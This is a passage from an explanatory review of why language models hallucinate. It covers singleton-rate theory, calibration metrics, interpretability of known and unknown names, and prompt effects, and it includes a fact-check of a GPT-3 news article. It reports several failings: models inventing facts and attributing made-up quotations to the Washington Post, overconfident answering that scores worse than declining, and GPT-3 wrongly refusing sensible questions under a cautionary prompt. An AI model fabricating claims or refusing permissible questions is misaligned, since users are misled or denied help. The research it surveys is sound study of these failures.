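Assuming error-free training text makes the argument stronger, because real text contains mistakes that a model can also learn. The other assumptions can fail in ways that lower the error rate.

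One assumption is that users ask questions in the same proportions as the answers appear in the training data. Kalai and colleagues call this unrealistic and expect more errors when it doesn't hold. But people probably ask about famous people's birthdays more often than obscure people's, and in that case a model could do better than its singleton rate suggests.

The assumption that facts have no pattern fits birthdays well, but it fits many other facts less well. A steel suspension bridge is more likely to date from 1934 than from 1734, so a model can narrow down the year, though rarely to a single one. In science the patterns are stronger. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, object that an earlier version of the theorem, by Kalai and Vempala (2024), treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true.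 Under that assumption, a model could almost never produce a new truth. They instead define a "frontier" of candidate statements that the training data make plausible but do not settle. If each candidate on the frontier has a 50% chance of being true, a model that writes about them should produce one discovery for every hallucination.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that a model cannot avoid hallucination just by giving up calibration. They define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data, and prove that a model with a substantial innovation rate hallucinates with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data alone does not change this. The proof keeps the assumption that unseen statements are equally likely to be true and that few of them are. Almost any new statement is then false, so the result is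 unsurprising. It implies that when there is no pattern to go by, a model must stick to what it has seen to avoid hallucination, as model B does.

### Tests of the prediction

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the link between singletons and hallucination by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They first used bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. The data were 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. A bigram model can combine parts of two records, for example by giving a film the wrong director. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%.

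The slope of one half is consistent with the theorem, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which rose along with the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns did not check whether the exact numbers satisfied the inequality, since the exact relationship varied with the model and the data. They also fine-tuned four small transformers, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Data with fewer singletons again led to fewer hallucinations.

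To test whether calibration plays the role the theory gives it, the researchers deliberately made models overconfident by repeating some training examples. For the smallest T5 model, at a singleton rate of about 28%, they repeated 5% of the biographies ten times at the end of training. Hallucinations fell by roughly 40%, while accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. The repetition resembles a move from model A towards model B, because it concentrates probability on facts the model has seen.

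The effect was weaker in the GPT-2 models, which are the most relevant to GPT-3 because they share its left-to-right design. Repetition at the start of training reduced their hallucination by 8–10%, but repetition at the end made it worse. The theory does not explain why the timing should matter so much or why it should depend on the architecture. The journal lists the reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of the Georgia Institute of Technology. These initials and affiliations match Kalai and Vempala, so the review was probably not independent of the theory under test.

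Uzunoglu and colleagues ran a similar test on a much larger and more recent model, gpt-oss-20b. They fine-tuned it to name a material's chemical formula from its properties, and counted a combination of elements as a singleton if it occurred once in the training set. They then tested the model on held-out materials from the same database. Training sets with more singletons led to more hallucinated formulas, but also to more correct formulas that were not in the training set. This supports the idea that singletons lead a model to produce statements that are not in its training data. It also shows that when the facts have some structure, some of these new statements are true. The count of hallucinations may be a little high, because the researchers did not count a formula as correct if it met the requirements but differed from the recorded one.

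None of these experiments varied the singleton rate while pretraining a large model. Their results match the predicted direction in small models and in fine-tuning, but the 20% in the birthday example is still a theoretical figure.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue that no training method or architecture can eliminate hallucination. They imagine a world in which every question has exactly one correct answer, and say that a model hallucinates if it fails to give that answer to some question. Their proof uses diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor invented to compare infinite sets. List all the models and all the questions, and let each model answer each question:

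| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Correct answer | no | yes | no |

The correct answers in the last row are the reverse of those on the diagonal, so model 1 is wrong on question 1, model 2 on question 2, and so on, however long the list is. If the correct answer to each question instead differs from those of all the models listed so far, every model is wrong on infinitely many questions. Xu and colleagues extend the result to any model that a computer can run.

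The mathematics is sound, but it relies on correct answers constructed so that the models get them wrong. It gives no reason to think that facts such as birthdays or opening years follow this pattern. Problems that take too long to compute are more realistic cases. For example, listing every string of *n* letters from a two-letter alphabet takes exponential time, and there are already more than a million strings at 20 letters.

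In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) restate the diagonal argument and add another based on undecidable problems. No program can determine whether every other program will eventually stop, so any model that answers such questions must be wrong on infinitely many of them. Their proof assumes the model can answer only yes or no.

Both arguments have the same gap, which is that a system can abstain from answering. Kalai and colleagues give a counterexample in their preprint, a system with a table of questions and answers, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and a calculator for sums such as 3 + 8. It answers any question that is in the table or is a well-formed sum, and outputs "I don't know" for anything else. It never hallucinates, so they conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. By their own theorem, the system must be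 badly calibrated, and it would predict text very poorly.

Xu and colleagues concede most of this. Their formal definition counts every output other than the correct answer as a hallucination, which would include "I don't know", but they accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They also exempt models that draw on outside knowledge, such as a database. Their remaining claim is that no model can answer every possible question correctly, which Kalai and colleagues do not dispute. The two sides mostly disagree about whether an unanswered question is the same kind of failure as a false answer, and for someone who relies on the output, it usually is not.

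Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, separately object that infinitely many questions can still have a tiny total probability. For example, there are infinitely many questions longer than a million words, but almost nobody asks one. They prove that a suitable algorithm with enough good data can bring the probability of hallucination as close to zero as desired, even if the diagonal argument holds. But their theorem assumes nothing about patterns in the answers, so "enough" data must include nearly every question that people are likely to ask. GPT-3's training data fall far short of that for one-off facts, so the result doesn't conflict with the singleton bound.

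A model that fits its training text well and samples from what it has learned will state some falsehoods about facts the text did not cover. Later training can reduce these falsehoods, but the model then answers fewer questions, and scoring rules that reward guessing work against the reduction.

### Falsehoods copied from the training text

Unlike the error-free text considered so far, real web text repeats popular misconceptions, so a false statement can be common and easy to learn. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) built *TruthfulQA* to measure how often models reproduce such falsehoods. Its 817 questions cover 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics. The researchers wrote questions that some people would answer falsely because of a mistaken belief.

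Lin and colleagues tested GPT-3, GPT-2, the open models GPT-Neo and GPT-J, and a model based on T5. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. Many of the false answers matched popular misconceptions. The questions target such misconceptions, so the gap is weak evidence of how often the same models would be wrong on ordinary questions.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that some people answer wrongly because of misconceptions, the largest models were generally the least truthful. On the ordinary trivia questions of TriviaQA, larger versions of GPT-3 were more accurate. Both results follow from better imitation of the training text. Suppose 70% of the web pages that discuss a question repeat the same misconception. A model that fits the text perfectly will repeat it 70% of the time. A small model that has learned neither the misconception nor the truth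 might instead say something vague that isn't false. When most pages give the right answer, better imitation makes the model more accurate.

If this explanation is right, making a model larger will not stop it from repeating falsehoods found in web text as long as it is trained only to imitate that text. Lin and colleagues drew that conclusion and recommended fine-tuning with a different objective. Newer models are a poor test of the effect of size because developers have changed the training as well. Kalai and colleagues note in their preprint that training after pretraining has reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, so a large recent model that avoids them does not show that size has stopped being harmful on such questions. The 2021 finding is best read as applying to models trained only to imitate text.

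More documents from the same source would help with invented birthdays by filling in some of the missing ones, but they would not help with copied falsehoods because they would repeat the same misconceptions.

### Poor models, unfamiliar questions and sampling

A model can fail even when the answer follows a simple rule and the training text contains many examples. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it always answered 2 or 3. Other chatbots gave answers as high as 7. The task is difficult for the same reason as GPT-3's word puzzles: the model reads tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one D. If the two models had similar training data, as the preprint assumes, their answers differ because of how they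 process the question.

The theory treats this as a high err_iiv with a different cause. The clearest case is the trigram model, an older kind of language model that predicts each word from only the previous two. The prompts "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so the model must give "her mind" the same probability after either prompt, and likewise "his mind". If the two prompts are equally common and only the matching pronoun counts as right, the model is wrong at least half the time, no matter how much text it was trained on.

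A poor model may also explain invented references, which language models have often produced. The singleton rate does not explain them, since few references should be singletons when publishers, authors and libraries list the same article many times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. This is plausible, though they do not test it, and it means that a low singleton rate does not guarantee accuracy.

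Unfamiliar questions also cause errors. A model asked whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier might answer "lead" because text more commonly describes lead as heavier than feathers, even though the two weights here are equal.

Finally, the way a program picks tokens affects how many errors reach the user, and a higher temperature usually produces more. The singleton bound applies to answers sampled in proportion to the model's probabilities, and picking the most probable answer can sometimes avoid these errors. Suppose the training text answers birthday questions with a date 70% of the time and with "I don't know" the other 30%. For a person absent from the training text, a calibrated model gives each date a probability of about 0.2%, so "I don't know" is by far the most probable response. Sampling would still produce a made-up date 70% of the time.

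Training on text can teach a model to admit ignorance only if the text contains such admissions, and people who do not know a fact, such as when a bridge opened, seldom write that they do not know it.

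## Can a model tell what it does not know?

A model that seldom writes "I don't know" may still contain information about which of its answers are likely to be wrong. Researchers have looked for this information in the probabilities a model assigns to its answers, the confidence it expresses in words, and its internal activations. For the same model, one of these can be a good indicator of which answers are wrong while another is a poor one.

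### How researchers measure calibration

Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. To measure it, researchers sort many answers by confidence, divide them into groups, and compare each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers. Suppose a model answers 500 questions, with these made-up results:

| Average confidence | Answers | Share correct | Gap |
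|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 100 | 54% | 1 point |
| 65% | 100 | 62% | 3 points |
| 75% | 100 | 70% | 5 points |
| 85% | 100 | 74% | 11 points |
| 95% | 100 | 80% | 15 points |

The average gap, called the expected calibration error, is 7 points. This model is overconfident, most of all where its confidence is highest.

A model that is right 60% of the time and always gives 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. Researchers therefore also measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The model that always gives 60% has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as chance. A model that gives 90% on half the questions and 30% on the rest, and is right at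 those rates, is also perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.81.

The Brier score combines both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so a lower score is better. The first model scores 0.24 and the second 0.15. A model that always gave 50% confidence would score 0.25.

### Probabilities, words and activations

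The probability a model assigns to an answer depends on the answer's wording as well as its content. Asked for the capital of France, a model might answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, so the probability of any one of these understates its confidence that the capital is Paris. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the whole answer is a single letter.

When a model writes "I'm 90% sure", it predicts the "90" like any other token, and nothing in pretraining directly ties that number to the probability that the answer is right. Further training can create such a link. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence in words. The stated confidence was calibrated, and it stayed moderately so on questions unlike those used in training.

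Without such training, the uncertainty a model expresses in words can differ from the uncertainty in its probabilities. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a base model for classical Chinese whose perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model, was 2.39 times as high for invented historical events as for real ones. Yet the model expressed uncertainty more often on questions it could answer than on those it could not. Expressions of uncertainty are often stylistic in classical Chinese texts, so the model learned to use them where a writer would.

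A model's activations can carry information that affects neither its answer nor its stated confidence. Researchers look for such information by training a small classifier on the activations to predict whether an answer is right, or by altering the activations and observing the output.

### Models judging their own answers

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested four Anthropic language models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models were well calibrated, even on TruthfulQA. Calibration generally improved with size and with examples in the prompt.

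Calibration depended heavily on the layout of the question. It was worse when the models had to write out the chosen answer instead of its letter, and when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", which even the largest model chose too rarely. The models were evidently better at comparing options than at rejecting all of them, and declining to answer an open question is more like the latter.

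Kadavath and colleagues had a model answer open questions, then showed it each question with its answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. They called the probability it gave to "true" P(True). With no demonstrations, P(True) was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated. With 20, it was reasonably well calibrated, and answers that scored above 50% were far more likely to be correct than the model's answers overall. The demonstrations improved calibration more than they improved how well P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones. Much of the information about which answers were right was therefore available without demonstrations, as was much of GPT-3's knowledge of trivia.

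The models judged their own answers less accurately than answers written by people. Every model was also better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models. This makes sense, since a model usually gives a fairly high probability to the wrong answers it generates.

The model was better at judging whether an answer was right when it saw several of its own answers at once. In one prompt, the question was who the third US president was, and the five sampled answers were James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson and George Washington. The model then had to judge whether Monroe was right. Seeing several answers helped more with short answers than with mathematics and code.

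### Predicting whether it can answer

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. They called this prediction P(IK), for "I know". Each model answered every training question 30 times, and the target for the prediction was the share of correct answers. The researchers added an output to the network for the prediction and fine-tuned the whole model. The table gives the AUROC of the 52-billion-parameter model after training on trivia alone and after training on the first four tasks together.

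| Task | Trained on trivia | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Training on trivia helped the model predict its success on other tasks, but those predictions were often badly calibrated. On LAMBADA, the model predicted a low chance of success for nearly every question, and its Brier score was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always predicting 50%.

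The predictions also changed with text in the prompt, although the model was trained on questions without source material. P(IK) was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and it rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

A model could predict well whether it can answer a question by learning which questions are hard for everyone. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models with different pretraining data, using trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. The first model's average P(IK), its predicted probability of knowing the answer, was 46.3% on the questions that only it got right and 40.8% on those that only the other got right. The second model's corresponding averages were 47.7% and 40.9%. The predictions therefore contain some information about the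 particular model, but the differences are small, and much of P(IK) may reflect general difficulty.

### GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning

Developers usually train a base model further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which favours answers that score highly on a model of human preferences. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) charts GPT-4's calibration before and after this training on part of MMLU, a set of four-option questions in 57 subjects. The charts compare the probability that GPT-4 gave each option with how often that option was right. The base model was highly calibrated, and the further training made its calibration significantly worse.

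This was probably not because GPT-4 had lost knowledge, since the versions before and after RLHF did equally well on average on multiple-choice exams. The charts do not cover free-text answers, where most hallucinations occur.

A likely reason is the change in training objective. Pretraining penalizes misplaced confidence, but reinforcement learning raises the probability of whichever answer earns the most reward, even if the base model had good reason to be unsure.

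Kadavath and colleagues had already found poor calibration in RLHF versions of their own models. They largely corrected it on three tests by setting the temperature to 2.5, which flattens the distribution. For example, probabilities of 97% and 3% become 80% and 20%. A higher temperature doesn't change which option is more likely, so the models had kept much of the information about which answers were doubtful. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that this adjustment can't repair.

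### What later models show

Calibration varies widely even between models from one company. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that GPT-4 correctly answered 93% of the US medical licensing questions in a group where it gave its answers an average probability of 0.96. For GPT-3.5, only 55% of answers with a similar probability were right.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues extended the test to open questions. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Across more than 650 combinations of model, dataset and answering style, nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including some with under a billion parameters. Instruction-tuned models were often overconfident.

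In a comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B, the base version and a version fine-tuned to imitate example answers were better calibrated than a version trained further on preferences between answers. This further training used direct preference optimisation, a different method from InstructGPT's reinforcement learning, but neither method rewards a model for matching its confidence to its accuracy.

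Nakkiran and colleagues attribute base models' calibration to the fact that a model lowers its loss when it corrects misplaced confidence. This is much like the explanation that the lower bound on hallucination gives for the small calibration gap. To make that correction on open questions, a model must be able to predict from the question alone how its answers will be distributed.

A model that reasons step by step often cannot predict its own answer in advance, since it may have to do the calculation to know the result. Base models that reasoned through mathematics problems were badly calibrated and underconfident. On school mathematics, their most common answer was almost always right, even though many of the 50 attempts at a problem ended in a different one.

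More recent models can adjust how often they answer, but not by enough. Kalai and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 factual questions along with the scoring rule. The models declined more often when the rule penalized wrong answers more heavily. But under a rule equivalent to gaining one point for a right answer and losing three for a wrong one, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question. Under that rule, a model should answer only when its answer is more than 75% likely to be right, and the negative scores mean that fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right.

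### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) examined the activations of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B. It used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features correspond to a recognisable concept.

Ferrando and colleagues asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. One feature was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones, across all four categories. For instance, the film title "12 Angry Men" activated the first feature, and the invented title "20 Angry Men" activated the second.

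They then changed these features in the chat version of the smaller Gemma model and tested it on 100 questions about unknown names. Normally the model declined only some of these questions. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, it declined nearly all of them, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. When they removed that feature's direction from the model's weights, it declined far less often. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly and led the model to invent an answer about a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the other two models.

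The researchers found the features with autoencoders trained on the base model, which had not been trained to decline questions. Pretraining had therefore produced a signal for unfamiliar names, and chat training apparently linked it to refusals.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they gave the model the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball". When they asked about Batkin in an assistant chat, it replied that it could find no record of such an athlete.

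In the chat setting, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default. Features for familiar names and known answers suppress this group, which allows the model to answer. Three questions illustrate how this can go right or wrong:

| Question | Known-name and known-answer features | "Can't answer" features | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paper by Josh Batson | inactive | active | declines |
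| Michael Jordan's sport | active | weak or inactive | basketball |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | weakly active | suppressed | names a paper he did not write |

Karpathy is a well-known AI researcher, and his name was familiar enough to suppress the model's default refusal. The model could not name one of his papers, so it named a famous paper in his field instead.

Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by changing the features. When they activated the known-answer features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they inhibited these features on the Jordan question, the model sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified". Inhibiting them strongly enough on the Karpathy question made the model decline to answer.

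The account is incomplete. The changes had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, and activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question. The tracing method also gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Asking the same question several times

Repeated sampling can reveal uncertainty without access to a model's activations. A program asks the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning and measures how much they vary. Li and Du describe the usual measure, semantic entropy. It equals −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of answers in each group, and is zero if all the answers agree. The hypothetical answers below show why the grouping matters and where the method fails.

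| Question | Five sampled answers | Entropy of exact wordings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | "Paris" three times, "It's Paris", "The capital is Paris" | 0.95 | 0 |
| When did the bridge open? | "1931" three times, "1929", "1932" | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Where was Barack Obama born? | "Chicago" five times | 0 | 0 |

The wording of the answers varies as much for Paris as for the bridge, but only the answers about the bridge disagree. A program typically groups answers by using a second model to check whether two answers imply each other. Li and Du note that these judgements are noisy and that the groups can depend on the order in which the program compares the answers. They propose letting an answer belong partly to several groups.

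Obama was born in Honolulu, so the answers about him are all wrong, but their entropy is as low as that of the correct answers about Paris. Sampling measures how concentrated a model's probability is, and a common misconception or a strong association can concentrate it on a wrong answer.

Kalai and colleagues used a simple version of this method on the same four recent models. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it declined to answer. The percentages below are calculated from the rounded scores Kalai and colleagues reported on 4,326 questions, for prompts that did not include a scoring rule. The models ran with default settings, so the table is not a fair ranking of them.

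| Model | Right, before → after | Wrong, before → after | Wrong among answers still given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 25% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 37% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors in three models and a third in the fourth, but it also removed some right answers. Many errors passed because the model gave the same wrong answer twice. More samples would catch some of these, but not an error the model makes every time.

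### Do these signals amount to knowing?

There is strong evidence that a model knows its limits, if this only means that it has information that predicts some of its errors and that this information can affect its behaviour. The feature experiments show this effect on behaviour directly. A research overview in *Beyond Calibration* (2026) concludes that language models can often tell questions they are likely to get right from those where they are uncertain, but are still frequently overconfident, especially on problems that need a lot of reasoning or differ from their training data.

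It is less clear that a model checks its own memory for an answer. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* points out that the mechanism for recognising a name appears to be separate from the one that retrieves facts about it. A model could therefore answer questions about its knowledge by recognising a name, without checking whether it can retrieve any facts about it, and the Karpathy error fits this interpretation.

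Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that internal signals show whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. In their example, a model has learned a strong link between Barack Obama and Chicago. The link helps the model answer correctly that he studied there, but can also lead it to answer wrongly that he was born there.

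They tested this with 12,293 factual prompts on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. To identify wrong answers that relied on associations with the subject, they blocked attention from the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they counted the error as association-driven. This cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, but using two other interventions that weren't part of the sorting, they also found that these errors arise in much the same way as correct answers.

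For Llama, existing detection methods separated association-driven errors from correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.69, at worst no better than chance, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for other errors. When trained to decline, the model learned to decline only 33% of the questions behind association-driven errors, compared with 82% of those behind other errors.

Association-driven errors made up 16% of Llama's errors overall, but about 29% of its errors on the most popular subjects, measured by Wikipedia page views. If people mostly ask about well-known subjects, these errors could make up a larger share of its errors in everyday use than in the test.

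## How does the prompt make unsupported statements more or less likely?

A base model continues its input as whatever kind of document the input appears to be. In-context learning depends on this. For example, three lines of translated words look like a word list, so the model adds another translation. Hallucination can arise in the same way. If the input looks like a news report, the model writes one, with names, figures and quotations, whether or not it has any facts about the event.

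The Bayesian account of in-context learning can express this in numbers. Suppose a prompt asks when the bridge from the earlier example opened, the model has not learned the year, and the text could be one of two kinds of document. In a quiz with an answer key, "unknown" follows such a question 1% of the time. In a list that includes unanswerable questions, it follows 60% of the time. With made-up weights:

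| Prompt | Weight on the quiz | Weight on the mixed list | Probability of "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 95% | 5% | 4% |
| The question after examples that include "unknown" | 20% | 80% | 48% |

The model has the same information about the bridge in both rows. Only its estimate of the document has changed.

### News articles without the news

When Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 the first sentence of a proposed news article, it often treated the sentence as a tweet and continued with replies or follow-up tweets. When they instead put three earlier news articles in the prompt, followed by the title and subtitle of a new one, GPT-3 reliably wrote short news articles.

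"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" tested whether readers could recognise news articles written by GPT-3. The prompts used 25 titles and subtitles from the news site Newser, all from early 2020 and none in the training data. Each of the eight model sizes wrote five articles per title, and a program kept the one closest in length to the human-written article, so that nobody could pick the best. About 80 US readers per model each judged 25 articles of around 200 words, roughly half of them written by people. They chose from five options, from "very likely written by a human" to "very likely written by a machine", with "I don't know" in the middle.

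Readers were right 52% of the time with the 175-billion-parameter model, not counting "I don't know" answers. The 95% confidence interval is 49% to 54%, so they may have done no better than guessing. They were right 76% of the time with the smallest model and 86% with a deliberately bad control model. Readers also spent longer on the larger models' articles, so carelessness does not explain their lower accuracy. In a smaller test with articles of about 500 words, readers were again right 52% of the time with GPT-3, compared with 88% for the control.

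The control model had no example articles, but it also had only 160 million parameters and more randomness in its sampling, so the gap between 52% and 86% does not measure the effect of the examples alone. The eight model sizes all had the same prompts, so comparing them better isolates the effect of size.

The experiment also did not test accuracy. Brown and colleagues told readers not to look anything up, and they point out that false statements can reveal that a model wrote an article, since the model has no access to the facts behind the headline.

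### Checking the article that fooled the most readers

Readers had the most trouble with an article titled "United Methodists Agree to Historic Split", with the subtitle "Those who oppose gay marriage will form their own denomination". Only 12% of their judgements correctly identified it as machine-written.

The headline refers to a January 2020 plan. UM News' *Diverse leaders' group offers separation plan* reports that 16 bishops and other leaders of the United Methodist Church proposed letting traditionalist congregations leave and form a new denomination. The Church's General Conference still had to approve the plan. The proposal followed a February 2019 vote in St. Louis (UM News, *Daily Digest*, 2019), in which delegates decided 438 to 384 to keep the bans on LGBTQ clergy and same-sex weddings and to increase the penalties (UM News, *2019 General Conference passes Traditional Plan*,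 2019). Christianity Today (2021) is the source for the new denomination's name.

| GPT-3's claim | What the sources report |
|---|---|
| The Church agreed to split after two days of debate. | False. A small group negotiated a proposal between August and December 2019. |
| The new denomination would be conservative. | True. |
| A majority voted for stricter rules at the annual conference in May. | Partly true. The vote took place at a special session in February. |
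| Opponents of the stricter rules would leave. | False. Traditionalists, who favoured the restrictions, would leave. |
| The new church would be the "Christian Methodist denomination". | False. Its founders called it the Global Methodist Church. |
| The Church claims 12.5 million members. | Close. UM News gives 13 million. |
| It was the largest US Protestant denomination in the early 20th century. | False as written. The United Methodist Church dates from 1968. |
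| In 1968, about 10% of members left to form the Evangelical United Brethren Church. | False. That church merged with the Methodist Church in 1968 to create the United Methodist Church. |
| In 2016, two regional conferences voted on transgender clergy. | Probably false. The 2020 plan still proposed to create regional conferences. |

Some of these errors are easier to excuse than others. GPT-3 was following its prompt when it wrote that the Church had agreed, because the agreement was in the headline. Newser's human-written *United Methodists Agree to Historic Split* (2020) used the same headline but explained that the conference would have to approve the plan in May. The public plan did not name the new denomination, so no model could have learned the name, though GPT-3 could have left it out. The pandemic later forced the May vote to be postponed, according to MPR News' *With split delayed,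 United Methodists face a year in limbo* (2020).

The claim about who would leave is harder to excuse because it contradicts the subtitle in the prompt, which makes it an intrinsic hallucination by Ji and colleagues' definition. It also conflicts with the article's opening, which calls the new denomination conservative.

GPT-3's article credits the *Washington Post* and attributes several quotations to it. The real Newser article also credits the *Post*, since such reports normally name their sources. GPT-3 had no *Post* report on the plan to quote from, so it reproduced the form of an attributed quotation and made up the words.

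### Examples of questions left unanswered

If a model infers from its prompt whether questions always get answers, examples of declined questions should make it decline more often. The GPT-3 experiments did little to encourage this. The appendix to Brown and colleagues' paper prints one formatted example for each task, and none of the question-answering examples shows a declined question. The three closed-book examples all come with an answer, and declining would also have scored no points in the closed-book tests.

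SQuAD 2.0 may be an exception. This reading test includes questions with no answer in the supplied passage. Some of the 16 demonstrations in its prompts may have included such questions, although the printed example does not.

Users soon noticed that GPT-3 answered absurd questions. When asked how many eyes the sun has, it answered "one". Nick Cammarata of OpenAI commented that GPT-3 is not trying to be right and that "it's trying to complete what it thinks the AI would do". He added an introduction to the prompt. It described a conversation with a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense, and it gave two examples of nonsense questions.

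*Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* tested a longer version of this prompt, with eight ordinary questions and five nonsense ones as examples. GPT-3 gave the prompt's reply for nonsense to 14 of 15 new nonsense questions, such as how much red weighs, but also to 7 of 36 sensible questions. Five of those seven asked for things GPT-3 could not know, such as Larry Page's email password, so declining was reasonable even though the questions weren't nonsense. GPT-3 still named a winner when asked about the 2055 World Series, which has not been played.

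GPT-3's wrong refusals reflected patterns in the prompt's examples. It dismissed the question of how a computer hard drive works when both examples beginning with "how" were nonsense, but answered correctly after the tester added two sensible ones. It also refused to explain why Hawaii has so many rainbows, probably because one of the nonsense examples mentioned rainbows and Hawaii.

Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was separating common questions from unusual ones rather than sense from nonsense, and therefore added a third option, "I don't know", to the prompt, with one example of each kind of reply. The example for "I don't know" asked for the name of Abraham Lincoln's barber. GPT-3 then answered "I don't know" when asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet and whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the *Iliad*. When it gave an answer, it was right five times and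 wrong twice.

Davis also ran some of the questions with the earlier prompt, which did not include "I don't know" as an option. GPT-3 gave wrong answers to the questions it had declined with his prompt. The new option therefore prevented some false statements, but it also kept GPT-3 from answering several easy questions. With only about two dozen questions, he could not measure either effect precisely.

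Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, ran a larger test with 1,032 unanswerable questions and 2,337 answerable ones. The unanswerable questions included matters of taste, predictions and open scientific problems. The researchers gave models the questions alone, with an instruction that "The answer is unknown" is an acceptable reply, or with that instruction and six examples, three of them unanswerable.

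The models were scored by F1, which is high only if a model flags most unanswerable questions and few answerable ones. Adding an instruction and examples to the question raised the largest base GPT-3 model's score by 27.96% and brought it closer to the scores of the InstructGPT models.

Part of that gain may come from the scoring method. A program counted a reply as uncertain if it resembled one of 16 reference sentences, such as "The answer is unknown." All three unanswerable examples end with nearly the same words, so they taught the model to express uncertainty in a way the program would recognise. The test also used questions that nobody can answer, and recognising those is different from recognising that the model lacks a particular fact, such as the year a bridge opened.

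### Instructions to be cautious

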